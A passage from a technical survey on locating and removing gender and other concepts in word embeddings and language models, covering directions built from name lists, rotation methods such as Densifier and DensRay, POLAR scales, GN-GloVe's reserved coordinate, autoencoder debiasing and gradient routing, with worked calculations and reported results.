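where p is the direction from the pairs and q the grammatical one. With a cosine of 0.389, this removes about 15% of p's squared length. On the resulting direction, most of the lifeless objects they plotted lay near zero. Occupations did not balance: the feminine forms lay farther to the female side than the masculine forms lay to the male side.

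Spanish occupation words need a different edit because "enfermera" (female nurse) and "enfermero" (male nurse) ought to differ in gender, and setting both words' gender components to zero would erase that difference. Zhou and colleagues instead moved the two forms along the semantic gender direction until they were equally far from the middle. On their version of WEAT, which measures the imbalance between the forms, the score for 58 Spanish occupations fell from 3.69 to 0.31. As with the English analogies, the test measures something close to what the edit adjusts.

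Grammatical gender can easily outweigh social gender in word embeddings when researchers don't separate the two. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020), the WEAT effect size for masculine against feminine nouns was 1.9 in both German and Spanish. The link between gender and career or family was reliable in English and Dutch but not in German or Spanish. Reducing all words to their dictionary forms before training greatly reduced the grammatical effect. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of gender in BERT, takes such findings as a sign that bias tests made for English do not transfer easily to other languages.

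### Directions from people's names

Few concepts come with ready-made word pairs. Dev and Phillips instead averaged the vectors of names from one group, subtracted the average for another group and scaled the result to length 1. They first tried this on gender, with ten female and ten male names. The cosine between the new direction and the one from word pairs was 0.809, an angle of 36 degrees. The two clearly capture much the same thing, but "the" gender direction depends noticeably on which words one starts from. (Word frequency can distort it too.)

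They then applied the method to race, ethnicity and age. To see whether each direction held a prejudice as well as a group, they measured how strongly the names went with pleasant or unpleasant words before and after removing the direction from every vector. Half the names served to find the direction and the other half to test it:

| Groups of names | WEAT effect size before | After removal |
|---|---|---|
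| European-American and African-American | 1.803 | 0.425 |
| European-American and Hispanic | 1.461 | 0.480 |
| Young and old | 0.915 | 0.704 |

The large drops for race and ethnicity also appeared with names not used to find the direction, which is more convincing than a test on the same names would be. The words nearest the Hispanic end included "latino" and "hispanic", but also "drugs" and "illegal". A difference of averages captures whatever distinguishes the contexts of the two groups of names, so the direction mixes identity with prejudice.

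Age gave a weaker result, perhaps because first names are a poor guide to age. For example, the list of young names includes "Arthur" and the list of old names includes "Amy". *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (Dev, 2020) later extended the work to nationality and religion, using words for peoples and for followers of religions instead of first names.

### Concepts with many values

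A single direction suits a comparison of two groups better than it suits a concept like "animal", which includes mammals, birds and fish. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ways to represent such concepts in four language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The concepts were animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. For each example, such as "lion", they collected 100 sentences ending in that word and recorded the model's internal vector just before it. They then used ten methods to turn these vectors into a direction, a subspace or some other shape.

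To test a shape, the researchers drew random points from it and mixed each one into the model's internal vector while the model answered an unrelated request. If the shape represents animals, the answers should mention animals, and many different ones. Another language model rated the answers for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the request. A fourth rating measured the variety of examples. All four run from 0 to 2, and their harmonic mean, which one low rating pulls down sharply, is the final score:

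| Model | Two single-direction methods | Five subspace methods | Asking in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.68, 1.04 | 1.54–1.59 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.02, 1.14 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78, 1.10 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.60, 0.74 | 1.22–1.26 | 1.61 |

The subspaces did better in every model, though for Llama the gap to the better single direction was small compared with the variation across concepts and data splits. The subspaces also had the advantage of starting from the average vector for the concept, while the single directions started from zero. When Appapogu and colleagues started the subspaces from zero too, the scores dropped. Increasing the number of directions from one to 16 made little difference, so the results don't show that many-valued concepts need many directions.

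In the smallest model, even random points scattered in all directions around the average scored 1.39. In the other three models, they scored between 0.31 and 0.63, so the directions mattered too. A concept in these models seems to be a region with a location as well as a few directions of variation. PCA of gendered pairs cannot find the location, because subtracting each pair's midpoint removes it.

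The days of the week were a special case. In the larger Gemma model, a curve drawn in order through the average vectors of the seven days scored 1.93, while the best flat subspace scored 1.84. Curvature may therefore help for concepts with a natural order, even though Vargas and Cotterell found no benefit for gender.

The benchmark also tested the fixed vectors in each model's input table, which are closer to static embeddings. They scored below all five subspace methods in every model (0.43 in Llama, for example). Much of what makes these concepts usable therefore comes from context.

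Each of these methods will return a subspace for any list of words, even if the words share no concept. The dataset therefore includes a control set of unrelated nouns, such as "king", "rain", "bus" and "bread". The models could predict these nouns from their sentences about as well as the concept words, with the right noun among the top five guesses 89% to 97% of the time. The nouns are a fairer control than the random unit vectors from 2016 because they are real words in real sentences and lack only a shared concept.

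## Rotating an embedding so that one coordinate carries a concept

The methods in the previous section find a gender direction without moving the embedding's axes. Other methods rotate the axes so that the direction becomes a coordinate, which can then be read off, reweighted or deleted. They need only a list of words, each with one of two labels, rather than matched pairs such as "she" and "he". A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so this "gender coordinate" is still a gender direction. The experiments are useful because they measure how much of a concept one direction can capture.

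### Densifier

Rothe and colleagues named their method Densifier. The user chooses in advance which coordinates will hold the concept, and can choose any of them. For English, the group put sentiment in coordinate 1, concreteness in coordinate 11 and word frequency in coordinate 21.

Densifier then searches for a rotation that pushes words with different labels apart on the chosen coordinate ("war" and "peace") and pulls words with the same label together ("like" and "peace"). For a single coordinate, it looks for the direction q that maximises

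α × (sum of |q · (v − w)| over pairs with different labels) − (1 − α) × (sum of |q · (v − w)| over pairs with the same label),

where v and w are the vectors of the two words and α sets the balance between pushing and pulling.

Each training step adds a correction to the matrix that turns the axes, and the result is usually no longer a pure rotation, because it also stretches the space a little. After every step, Densifier therefore replaces the matrix with the nearest rotation. It splits the matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (a singular value decomposition), drops the stretch and multiplies the two rotations together. If a step is too large, the result is practically a random new rotation. Rothe and colleagues started with large steps and shrank them by 1% each time. The rotation changed erratically at first, then improved rapidly within about 50 steps.

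To test the sentiment coordinate, they used it to rank words that were not in the training list and compared the ranking with human labels. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.622 for English news vectors. On a set of Twitter words from a 2015 competition, it was 0.654, compared with 0.626 for the competition's winner. The Twitter coordinate placed "#blessed" and "#happy" among the most positive words, although the training list had no hashtags. About 300 labelled words were enough to find a good rotation.

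Concreteness did as well as sentiment, scoring 0.623, with "tree" and "truck" at one end and "fundamental" and "legitimate" at the other. Word frequency reached only 0.361 in English. Rothe and colleagues think this is because a vector reflects a word's contexts, and a rare word can appear in the same contexts as a common one. The frequency test was also harder in one respect, because the training words were either very common or fairly rare, while the test was to rank the 5,000 most common words. Concepts seem to differ in how well one coordinate can represent them, but the gap between 0.62 and 0.36 may exaggerate the difference.

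Some concepts don't fit on a single scale. In *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces* (Rothe and Schütze, 2016), part of speech worked best with eight coordinates, since nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs have no natural order. Positive and negative meaning fit on one coordinate. Flipping the sign of that coordinate for "hate" and looking up the nearest word gave "love". When the method ordered words from one opposite to the other, its rank correlation with a thesaurus was 0.84 for "beautiful" to "ugly" but 0.13 for "fat" to "skinny", presumably because "fat" and "skinny" are both negative.

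### How much fits into a few coordinates

Rothe and colleagues also predicted sentiment from the first few coordinates of the unrotated embedding. The predictions got worse once they used fewer than 200 coordinates. With principal components, the decline began below about 100. With Densifier's coordinates, the results were almost the same all the way down to one. Sentiment was therefore spread widely over the original coordinates and yet readable from a single direction. (They took the first coordinates rather than the best ones, so a well-chosen handful might have done better.)

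Training a small embedding from the start was a poor way to get the same compactness. On Twitter words, a 60-dimensional word2vec embedding reached a correlation of 0.568, compared with 0.661 for the 400-dimensional one.

The group then used the compressed vectors in a neural network that classifies tweets as positive, negative or neutral. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of a class's tweets that the network finds with the share of its guesses that are right:

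| Coordinates per word | F1 | Training speed (examples per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (original) | 0.623 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.620 | 85 |
| 4 | 0.608 | 178 |

Neither drop was statistically significant. However, the network also received ready-made sentiment scores for individual words, so some of the 0.608 may come from those scores rather than from the four coordinates.

### DensRay and its closed form

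Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, found a way to skip the training. Their method, DensRay, uses squared gaps instead of gaps, which turns the search into a problem with an exact solution. The squared gap between two words along q is

(q · (v − w))² = qᵀ (v − w)(v − w)ᵀ q.

If v − w = (a, b), then (v − w)(v − w)ᵀ is the matrix [[a², ab], [ab, b²]]. DensRay averages these matrices over the pairs with different labels and subtracts the average over the pairs with the same label to get a matrix A. The best direction is the q that maximizes qᵀAq.

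For the four words "he", "she", "king" and "queen" in their original coordinates, the calculation is:

| Pair | Difference (a, b) | a² | ab | b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he − she | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.44 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| he − queen | (0.4, 2.2) | 0.16 | 0.88 | 4.84 |
| king − she | (2.0, 1.0) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| king − queen | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.44 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| **Average, different labels** | | 1.76 | 1.68 | 2.74 |
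| he − king | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0.36 |
| she − queen | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0.36 |
| **Average, same label** | | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0.36 |
| **A (difference of the averages)** | | 1.12 | 2.16 | 2.38 |

So A = [[1.12, 2.16], [2.16, 2.38]]. The direction that maximises qᵀAq is the top eigenvector of A. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Here A turns (0.6, 0.8) into

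(1.12×0.6 + 2.16×0.8, 2.16×0.6 + 2.38×0.8) = (2.4, 3.2) = 4 × (0.6, 0.8),

which recovers the gender direction, with an eigenvalue of 4. The 4 has a simple meaning. Along this direction the male words lie at 1 and the female words at −1, so the squared gap between the groups is 2² = 4, and there is no gap within either group. The other eigenvector is (−0.8, 0.6). Its eigenvalue is −0.5 because, along it, words with the same label are on average farther apart than words with different labels.

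DensRay's formal definition also counts each word as paired with itself. These pairs add only zeros, but they halve the same-label average, so A becomes [[1.44, 1.92], [1.92, 2.56]]. The top eigenvector is still (0.6, 0.8), but each entry of A is now a product of two coordinates of a single vector, (1.2, 1.6), which is the average of the male words minus the average of the female words. Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings*, showed that whenever the two groups are the same size, DensRay gives the same direction as the difference of averages that Dev and Phillips used for names. Subtracting the same-label average is essential to this result, because it cancels the spread of words within each group, which could otherwise tilt the direction. All the other eigenvalues are then zero, so DensRay can return only one gender direction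 from equal-sized lists of male and female words, even if the embedding contains several.

DensRay can return more directions when it is given more groups. Liang and colleagues applied it to multilingual BERT, a language model trained on 104 languages, and found information about a word's language in about 100 rotated coordinates. With 104 groups, DensRay could not have found many more than that, so the number may reflect the method's limit.

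### A plain classifier did better

Dufter and Schütze compared both rotation methods with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups while allowing some mistakes. The direction perpendicular to the boundary can serve as the concept's coordinate, and the remaining axes can be any that complete a rotation.

The comparison covered seven sentiment tests in five languages and one test of concreteness. The average rank correlation was 0.580 for Densifier, 0.581 for DensRay and 0.618 for the support vector machine. The support vector machine's lead over DensRay was large in French (0.565 against 0.471) and negligible for English news vectors (0.625 against 0.623). One likely reason is that a classifier can account for how widely words vary in each direction, which a difference of averages ignores. Densifier failed badly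 on a few random samples of training words, and Dufter and Schütze traced these failures to the step that restores the rotation. DensRay was more stable because it has no such step.

In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) tested the plain difference of averages with ten positive and ten negative words. On English sentiment, their direction ranked a positive word above a negative one 92.2% of the time, compared with 91.0% for Densifier. This lead is small, and *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) had measured 93.3% for Densifier on the same task. The choice of words mattered far more than the choice of method. With only one word at each end, "good" and "bad" gave 92.4%, while "happy" and "evil" gave 67.2%.

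The 2016 study also tested Densifier on vectors trained on only about 20 million words of financial text. It scored 80.2%, while a method that passes labels from each word to its nearest neighbours scored 91.6%. In a small or specialised embedding, a word's neighbours may be a better guide to its sentiment than its position along any one direction that Densifier can find.

### Deleting the gender coordinate

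Once gender has its own coordinate, removing it is as simple as deleting one number from every vector. Dufter and Schütze did this and compared occupation words with "man" and "woman" before and after. Four occupations were among the five that leaned most towards "man" both times. The table gives their cosine similarities:

| Occupation | Man, woman before | Gap | Man, woman after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
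| hitman | 0.41, 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.40, 0.32 | 0.08 |
| skipper | 0.27, 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25, 0.17 | 0.08 |
| marksman | 0.31, 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.29, 0.21 | 0.08 |
| maestro | 0.30, 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.28, 0.20 | 0.08 |

About half of each gap remained. On the female side, the largest gap fell from 0.23, for "actress", to 0.11, for "lawyer". "Actress" dropped out of the top five, which is not clearly an improvement, since an actress is female by definition. The new top five were "lawyer", "ambassador", "attorney", "legislator" and "minister", which are not stereotypically female occupations. Some of the remaining gaps may therefore have little to do with gender and instead reflect other differences between the words "man" and "woman".

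Dufter and Schütze call this test qualitative and leave a rigorous one to future work, but the remaining gaps are still a reason not to assume that the other coordinates are free of gender. Densifier and DensRay both score a rotation only on the chosen coordinates, with no penalty for gender information left elsewhere. Suppose that on some other coordinate half the male words lie at 1, half at −1 and all the female words at 0. The male and female averages are equal, so DensRay, given groups of equal size, would not pick out this coordinate, yet a probe could classify every word from its absolute value there.

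Densifier's results stay about the same when the number of coordinates is reduced from many to one, but this doesn't show that only one coordinate carries the concept. If the extra coordinates held a second copy of the same information, adding them would not improve the predictions. These experiments show that one direction is sufficient to read a concept fairly well, but they don't test whether that direction is necessary.

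### POLAR and scales between opposites

*The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) replaces all the coordinates with named scales, rather than giving just one concept its own coordinate. It takes 1,468 pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and subtracts one word's vector from the other's to get a direction for each pair. It then expresses each word's vector as a weighted sum of these directions, and the weights are the word's new coordinates.

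Each of these weights depends on which other scales are in the set, unlike a projection onto a single scale. Suppose there are two scales, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a word whose vector is (0.6, 0.8). The word's projection on the first scale is 0.6, but its POLAR coordinates are 0 and 1, because the second scale alone reproduces it. With 1,468 scales and only 300 original dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights would reproduce a word, and POLAR uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares.

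Unlike a rotation, this changes the similarities between words. The correlation with one benchmark of human similarity ratings rose from 0.374 to 0.455 for GloVe and fell from 0.442 to 0.433 for word2vec. Scores on most other tasks rose or fell by a few per cent, so using the named scales caused little loss in performance.

To check whether the scales made sense, Mathew and colleagues showed three people ten scales for each of 100 words and asked them to pick the five that fitted best. Five of the ten were the word's strongest POLAR scales, and the other five came at random from the weaker half. The scale chosen most often was one of POLAR's five for 88% of the words, compared with 50% by chance. All five matched for 9% of the words, compared with 0.5% by chance. The top one or two scales are usually sensible, but the three people agreed with each other on only two or three of the five.

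On the scale from "man" to "women", "nurse" had a value of −3.834, on the women's side. Mathew and colleagues offer this result as a preliminary sign that POLAR could help to measure bias. The number means little by itself, because it depends on the other 1,467 scales and Mathew and colleagues report no values for other occupations to compare it with. POLAR labels the biases of the embedding it starts from but, as they also note, doesn't remove them.

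POLAR gives each word only one set of values, even if the word has several meanings. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to BERT, with scales between word senses instead of words. It used one scale for "black" and "white" as colours and another for them as ethnicities, and "coal" scored near zero on the ethnic scale. On a question-answering test, 86.85% of answers were exactly right with the SensePOLAR vectors, compared with 86.92% with the original vectors.

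### When concepts overlap

The axes of a rotated embedding are at right angles, so each concept can have its own coordinate only if the concepts' directions are at right angles too. Rothe and colleagues assumed that sentiment, concreteness and frequency were unrelated. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found that many concepts overlap. They used the fixed input vectors of newer language models, including Gemma 3, and built a direction for each of 28 scales, using ten pairs of opposites per scale. In Gemma 3, the projections of 301 words onto these directions correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. Many pairs of directions had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and scales that overlapped in the model also tended to correlate in the survey.

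Because concept directions overlap, moving a word along one can also move it along others. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to associate it with "kind" than with "cruel". Across all pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine between them. In the smallest Gemma model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. A transformation that removed much of the overlap also reduced agreement with human ratings by about 20%, so removing overlap can discard part of the concepts' meaning. If the gender direction overlaps with a direction for warmth, for example, a coordinate assigned to gender will also carry some information about warmth.

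### Rotations without word lists

Recent methods look for a useful rotation without any labels. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that link images and text. Its method, CEDAR, rotates an image's vector, sets all but the few largest coordinates to zero and rotates back. Training finds the rotation that best restores the original vectors. CEDAR then names each coordinate after the word with the nearest vector. Coordinate 347 was named "lure", and the images with the highest values on it showed anglers and caught fish. Other names may fit less well, since every coordinate has a nearest word even if no word is close to it.

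*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a rotation that splits a model's internal vectors into groups of coordinates rather than single coordinates. In a toy model with two groups of features, the rotation produced two six-dimensional subspaces, each of which depended on only one feature group.

Another approach chooses the rotation by its effect on a model's output. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied texts in which a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. "They" is correct, "she" repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" follows the stereotype. For each of these three strategies, the researchers searched for a rotation in which copying some coordinates from another text would change the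 pronoun as that strategy predicts. In an initial search of six models, copying coordinates in the best rotation for the stereotype produced the predicted pronoun 60% to 90% of the time. The subspaces for the stereotype and for the correct pronoun largely overlapped, so deleting the stereotype subspace might also damage the model's ability to track who goes by which pronoun.

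## Training an embedding with a coordinate reserved for gender

A rotation can only rearrange information already in the vectors. Researchers can also change the training so that one coordinate, chosen in advance, holds the gender information and the others hold as little of it as possible. If this works, deleting that coordinate from every word's vector removes gender from the embedding, and anyone who needs gender can leave it in.

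In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) built GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe with a coordinate reserved for gender. They objected to neutralise and equalise, the 2016 edit that subtracts a gender direction from finished vectors, for two reasons. It relies on a classifier to pick out the neutral words, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the embedding. It also destroys information about gender that medicine and social science may need.

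### The three terms of the loss

GN-GloVe splits each word's vector into a single reserved number, c, and a neutral part, a, which holds all the other numbers. It uses dictionary definitions to sort the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words. Training then minimises

loss = GloVe loss + 0.8 × separation term + 0.8 × neutrality term.

The GloVe loss is the usual squared error, calculated from the whole vector. The separation term drives male and female seed words apart on the reserved coordinate:

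separation term = −|sum of c over male seed words − sum of c over female seed words|.

Suppose c is 0.9 for "father", 0.7 for "king", −0.8 for "mother" and −0.6 for "queen". The sums are 1.6 for the male words and −1.4 for the female words. They differ by 3.0, so the term is −3.0, and moving the groups farther apart lowers it further. Rotating the axes changes this term but not the GloVe loss, so the axes are no longer interchangeable in training.

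On its own, the separation term has no lower limit. Training could keep stretching c in the word vectors and shrinking it in the neighbour vectors without raising the GloVe loss. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by keeping every number between −1 and 1. They also tried a version that pulls male words towards 1 and female words towards −1.

The neutrality term applies to the neutral part of the neutral words:

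neutrality term = sum of (v · a)² over the neutral words,

where v is the average difference between the neutral parts of paired male and female words. In other words, v is the gender direction within the neutral part. The program recalculates it at the start of each pass through the data. If v is (0.5, 0) and "nurse" has the neutral part (−0.4, 0.3), their dot product is −0.2 and the penalty is 0.04. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the −0.4 towards zero.

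Neither added term sets the value of c for a neutral word, but the GloVe loss still does. "Nurse" often appears near "she", so their dot product should be high. The neutrality term penalizes achieving this along v, but not through c. In the trained embedding, "housekeeper" and "doctor" lean towards different genders on the reserved coordinate, and "waiter" and "waitress" are also far apart on it. The coordinate therefore mixes definitional gender with stereotypes, and deleting it affects both.

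### What the neutral part can still hold

The neutrality term penalises a word's neutral part only along the direction v. With v still at (0.5, 0), suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have the neutral part (0, −0.6) and "engineer" and "carpenter" have (0, 0.6). All four penalties are zero, yet the second number separates the stereotypically female jobs from the stereotypically male ones. In a 300-dimensional embedding, the neutral part has 298 independent directions at right angles to v. The GloVe loss favours placing "nurse" and "receptionist" close together along these directions, because the two words share many contexts.

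There are two more gaps in the formula. It leaves out definitional words, so "mother" and "father" can still differ along v. It also doesn't scale v to length 1. If training moves the difference between "mother" and "father" from the neutral part into c, v gets shorter and the penalty on "nurse" weakens. Halving v cuts the penalty to a quarter, even if the vector for "nurse" stays the same. (Gonen and Goldberg later found that a good deal of gender information does survive in GN-GloVe.)

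### What the reserved coordinate achieved

Zhao and colleagues compared GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe and with GloVe after neutralise and equalise, all trained on Wikipedia:

| | GloVe | Neutralise and equalise | GN-GloVe | GN-GloVe without c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection of occupations on he–she | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.052 | – |
| Definitional pair chosen, all 440 items | 80.2% | 84.1% | 97.7% | – |
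| Definitional pair chosen, 40 items with unseen pairs | 57.5% | 25% | 75% | – |
| Pronoun score, stereotyped sentences | 76.2 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 70.0 |
| Pronoun score, reversed sentences | 46.0 | 54.9 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| Gap between the two pronoun scores | 30.2 | 15.7 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

The average projection fell by 35% to 0.052, a much smaller drop than with neutralise and equalise. But random vectors in 300 dimensions would average 0.046, so this measure had little left to detect. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether the projection included c, the coordinate that is supposed to hold gender. If it did, part of the remaining 0.052 may lie there.

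The next two rows come from the SemBias test. Each item has four word pairs, and the embedding's choice is the pair whose difference best matches he–she. One pair is definitional (waiter–waitress), one is stereotyped (doctor–nurse) and two are unrelated to gender (such as dog–cat). The test combines 22 definitional pairs with 20 stereotyped ones into 440 items.

The 97.7% overstates how well GN-GloVe handles unseen pairs, because 20 of the 22 definitional pairs were also seed words, which training had explicitly pushed apart. GN-GloVe got all 400 items with seed pairs right, but only 30 of the 40 with the two unseen pairs. Ordinary GloVe got 23 of those 40 right. The improvement suggests that the coordinate generalises beyond its seeds, but two word pairs are very little evidence, however many items they appear in.

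For the pronoun test, the group trained a system to identify whom a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous," "he" refers to the CEO, which fits the stereotype. The reversed version uses "she" instead, still referring to the CEO. A system unaffected by stereotypes would do equally well on both. With ordinary GloVe, the system's F1 score was 30.2 points lower on the reversed sentences. GN-GloVe reduced the gap to 20.5 points, and leaving out the gender coordinate c reduced it to 16.1.

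In the last step, which is the most informative for locating gender, the group deleted the coordinate c and trained the system on what remained, much as in the necessity test. The further drop of 4.4 points suggests that the system had been using stereotypes stored in c. The remaining 16.1 points could come from the neutral part or from the text used to train the system to resolve pronouns, and the experiment can't separate the two.

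Reserving the coordinate did little harm to the embedding's general quality. Accuracy on a standard analogy test fell from 70.8% to 68.9%, but agreement with human similarity ratings rose on five of six benchmarks.

GN-GloVe kept most of the associative bias found in GloVe. *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports a WEAT effect size for career and family of 1.605 in GloVe and 1.635 in GN-GloVe. For science and art, the effect size fell from 1.260 to 1.007. If these tests used the whole vectors, the reserved coordinate c contributed to the scores, so they show that the associations survived but not whether they lie in c or in the other coordinates.

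### Re-encoding finished vectors

GN-GloVe has to learn its vectors from scratch from a large body of text. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, instead started from finished vectors and trained an autoencoder, a network that converts each vector into a new one and then reconstructs an approximation of the original from it. They aimed to keep the gender of words like "beard" and "bikini" while removing it from words like "programmer", without reserving a coordinate for gender.

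The method uses four word lists: 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 neutral words and 166 stereotyped professions. The first two terms of the training loss are the errors of two small classifiers in recognising the feminine and the masculine words from their new vectors. The third term penalises the neutral and stereotyped words for any projection on the gender direction, as in GN-GloVe. The fourth term, the error in recovering the original vectors, has a weight of 1, while the others have a weight of 0.0001 each.

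On SemBias, the share of items on which the embedding chose the stereotyped pair fell from 10.9% to 8.0%. But Kaneko and Bollegala also trained an autoencoder without any of the gender terms, and its share was 8.2%, only one item out of 440 more than with the full method. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from re-encoding the vectors rather than from the terms meant to remove bias. On the WEAT test for career and family, Shin and colleagues likewise found little difference between the full method (1.567) and the plain autoencoder (1.569).

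Applying the full method to GN-GloVe raised its score on the unseen definitional pairs from 30 to 33 out of 40. The plain autoencoder reached 31.

Shin and colleagues designed a stronger penalty. Their autoencoder's internal vector has 5 coordinates for gender and 295 for the rest of a word's meaning. A second network learns to predict the 5 from the 295, and the autoencoder learns to prevent this. The second network can combine the 295 numbers in many ways, so the penalty covers far more than one direction. The method then copies each neutral word's internal vector, switches the copy's gender coordinates to the opposite gender, decodes both versions and averages the results. This produces an ordinary 300-number vector with no gender coordinate.

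One version of the method chose the definitional pair on every SemBias item, including those with unseen pairs, and reduced the career–family effect size to −0.089. The vectors also lost some meaning. When 18 people judged analogies completed by the embeddings, the average score for being free of gender bias rose from 0.447 to 0.644, but the score for making sense fell from 0.875 to 0.683.

The 295 coordinates may still contain gender information even if the second network cannot detect it. Kaneko and Bollegala cite an experiment by Elazar and Goldberg in which the opposing classifier did no better than chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards recovered much of the information that the training was meant to hide.

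### Fixing the meaning of coordinates with word lists

A reserved coordinate can also be used to read gender rather than remove it. Hurtado Bodell, Arvidsson and Magnusson (2019), in *Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors*, reserved one of 100 coordinates for gender or sentiment in embeddings of books, tweets and speeches from the US Congress. They used priors, which are assumptions about likely values that training combines with evidence from the text. For example, the priors might place "man" very close to 1 on the reserved coordinate and "woman" very close to −1.

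A strict version also held the other 99 coordinates of these anchor words near zero. This worked less well because it gave "brother" and "king" practically the same vector. Leaving those coordinates free and adding more anchor words improved the results.

To test the coordinate, Hurtado Bodell and colleagues checked whether names and gendered words that were not anchors fell on the correct side of zero. The coordinate generally did as well as or better than a direction calculated from word pairs in an ordinary embedding. The exception was gender in the congressional speeches, where the coordinate misclassified names such as "Madison" (also a founding father) and "Jordan" (also a country). The full vectors classified these names correctly, so the other 99 coordinates held gender information that the reserved one lacked.

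Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, assigned a concept to every coordinate. They took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus and added a cost to the GloVe loss for each listed word whose value on its group's coordinate was too low. The cost for a value x is

½ e^(−2x) if x is below 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise,

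with a weight of 0.1. At x = 0 it is 0.5, and at x = 1 it is about 0.09, so training pushes low values up strongly and mostly leaves high ones alone.

The added loss term directly affected only about 33,000 of the 90 million numbers in the word vectors, but the GloVe loss spread the concepts to other words. For example, "guerrilla" and "insurgency" scored high on the warfare coordinate without being on its word list. To check whether the coordinates made sense, the group showed five people sets of five words, four with high values on a coordinate and one with a low value, and asked them to find the odd one out. They were right about 71% of the time, compared with 28% for ordinary GloVe and 20% for guessing. Scores for word similarity and analogies rose slightly.

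Words with several meanings caused errors. The coordinate for taste included "polish", which brought in "Warsaw" and "Kraków". A coordinate's label can also be misleading. The one for paternity had high values for "mother" and "grandmother" as well as "father", so it seems to represent family rather than gender. The term added to the training objective only pulls listed words towards their coordinate. It doesn't keep the concept out of the other 299 coordinates, and the group did not test whether those coordinates were free of it.

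### Choosing the coordinate inside a neural network

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, placed a concept in one coordinate of a language model without adding anything to the loss. An error in predicting a word can normally change weights throughout the model, but gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the word. The researchers trained a transformer with 303 million parameters and chose coordinate 0 of its residual stream for "California". Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the learning signal through every other coordinate in layers 6 to 18.

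After training, the word most closely aligned with coordinate 0 was "California", followed by related forms and then by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which the researchers had not routed. When they changed only this coordinate while the model wrote, four of five sample texts mentioned California, compared with none of five without the change. The coordinate could therefore control the topic, but it captured more than California. The researchers did not delete it in this experiment, so other coordinates may have held the same information.

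Deleting a reserved coordinate can damage other concepts too, as a later experiment with colours showed. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small autoencoders to reproduce colours, with internal vectors of four or five numbers. They pulled red towards the first coordinate, using labels for about 0.09% of the examples. Deleting that coordinate ruined the reproduction of red, as intended, but it ruined cyan just as badly. Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel, and nothing had kept it off the same coordinate.

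Fraser and Wielopolski then added a term that pushed all colours away from the coordinate, while the labelled examples still pulled red towards it. In the best of 60 runs, deleting the coordinate now ruined red and left cyan intact, but results varied considerably between runs. They didn't train a new decoder on the remaining coordinates, so red may still have been recoverable from them. They have not yet tried the method on language, where they expect concepts to be harder to label and separate.

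## Searching the existing coordinates with classifiers

Most embeddings have no coordinate reserved for gender, so researchers have to search the coordinates that training happened to produce. The usual way to state the problem is to choose the k coordinates from which a probe best predicts a property on held-out data. For a set C of k coordinates, the score is

sum over held-out examples of log p(correct label | the coordinates in C),

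where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive: a probability of 0.9 for the correct label adds −0.11 to the score, and a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6.

A BERT vector has 768 coordinates, which form 294,528 pairs and about 2 × 10²² sets of ten, far too many to try them all. A greedy search trains far fewer probes. It starts with the best single coordinate and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score. But it still has to train a new probe for every candidate at every step, or about 37,000 probes to choose 50 coordinates for one property.

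### A probe that needs fitting only once

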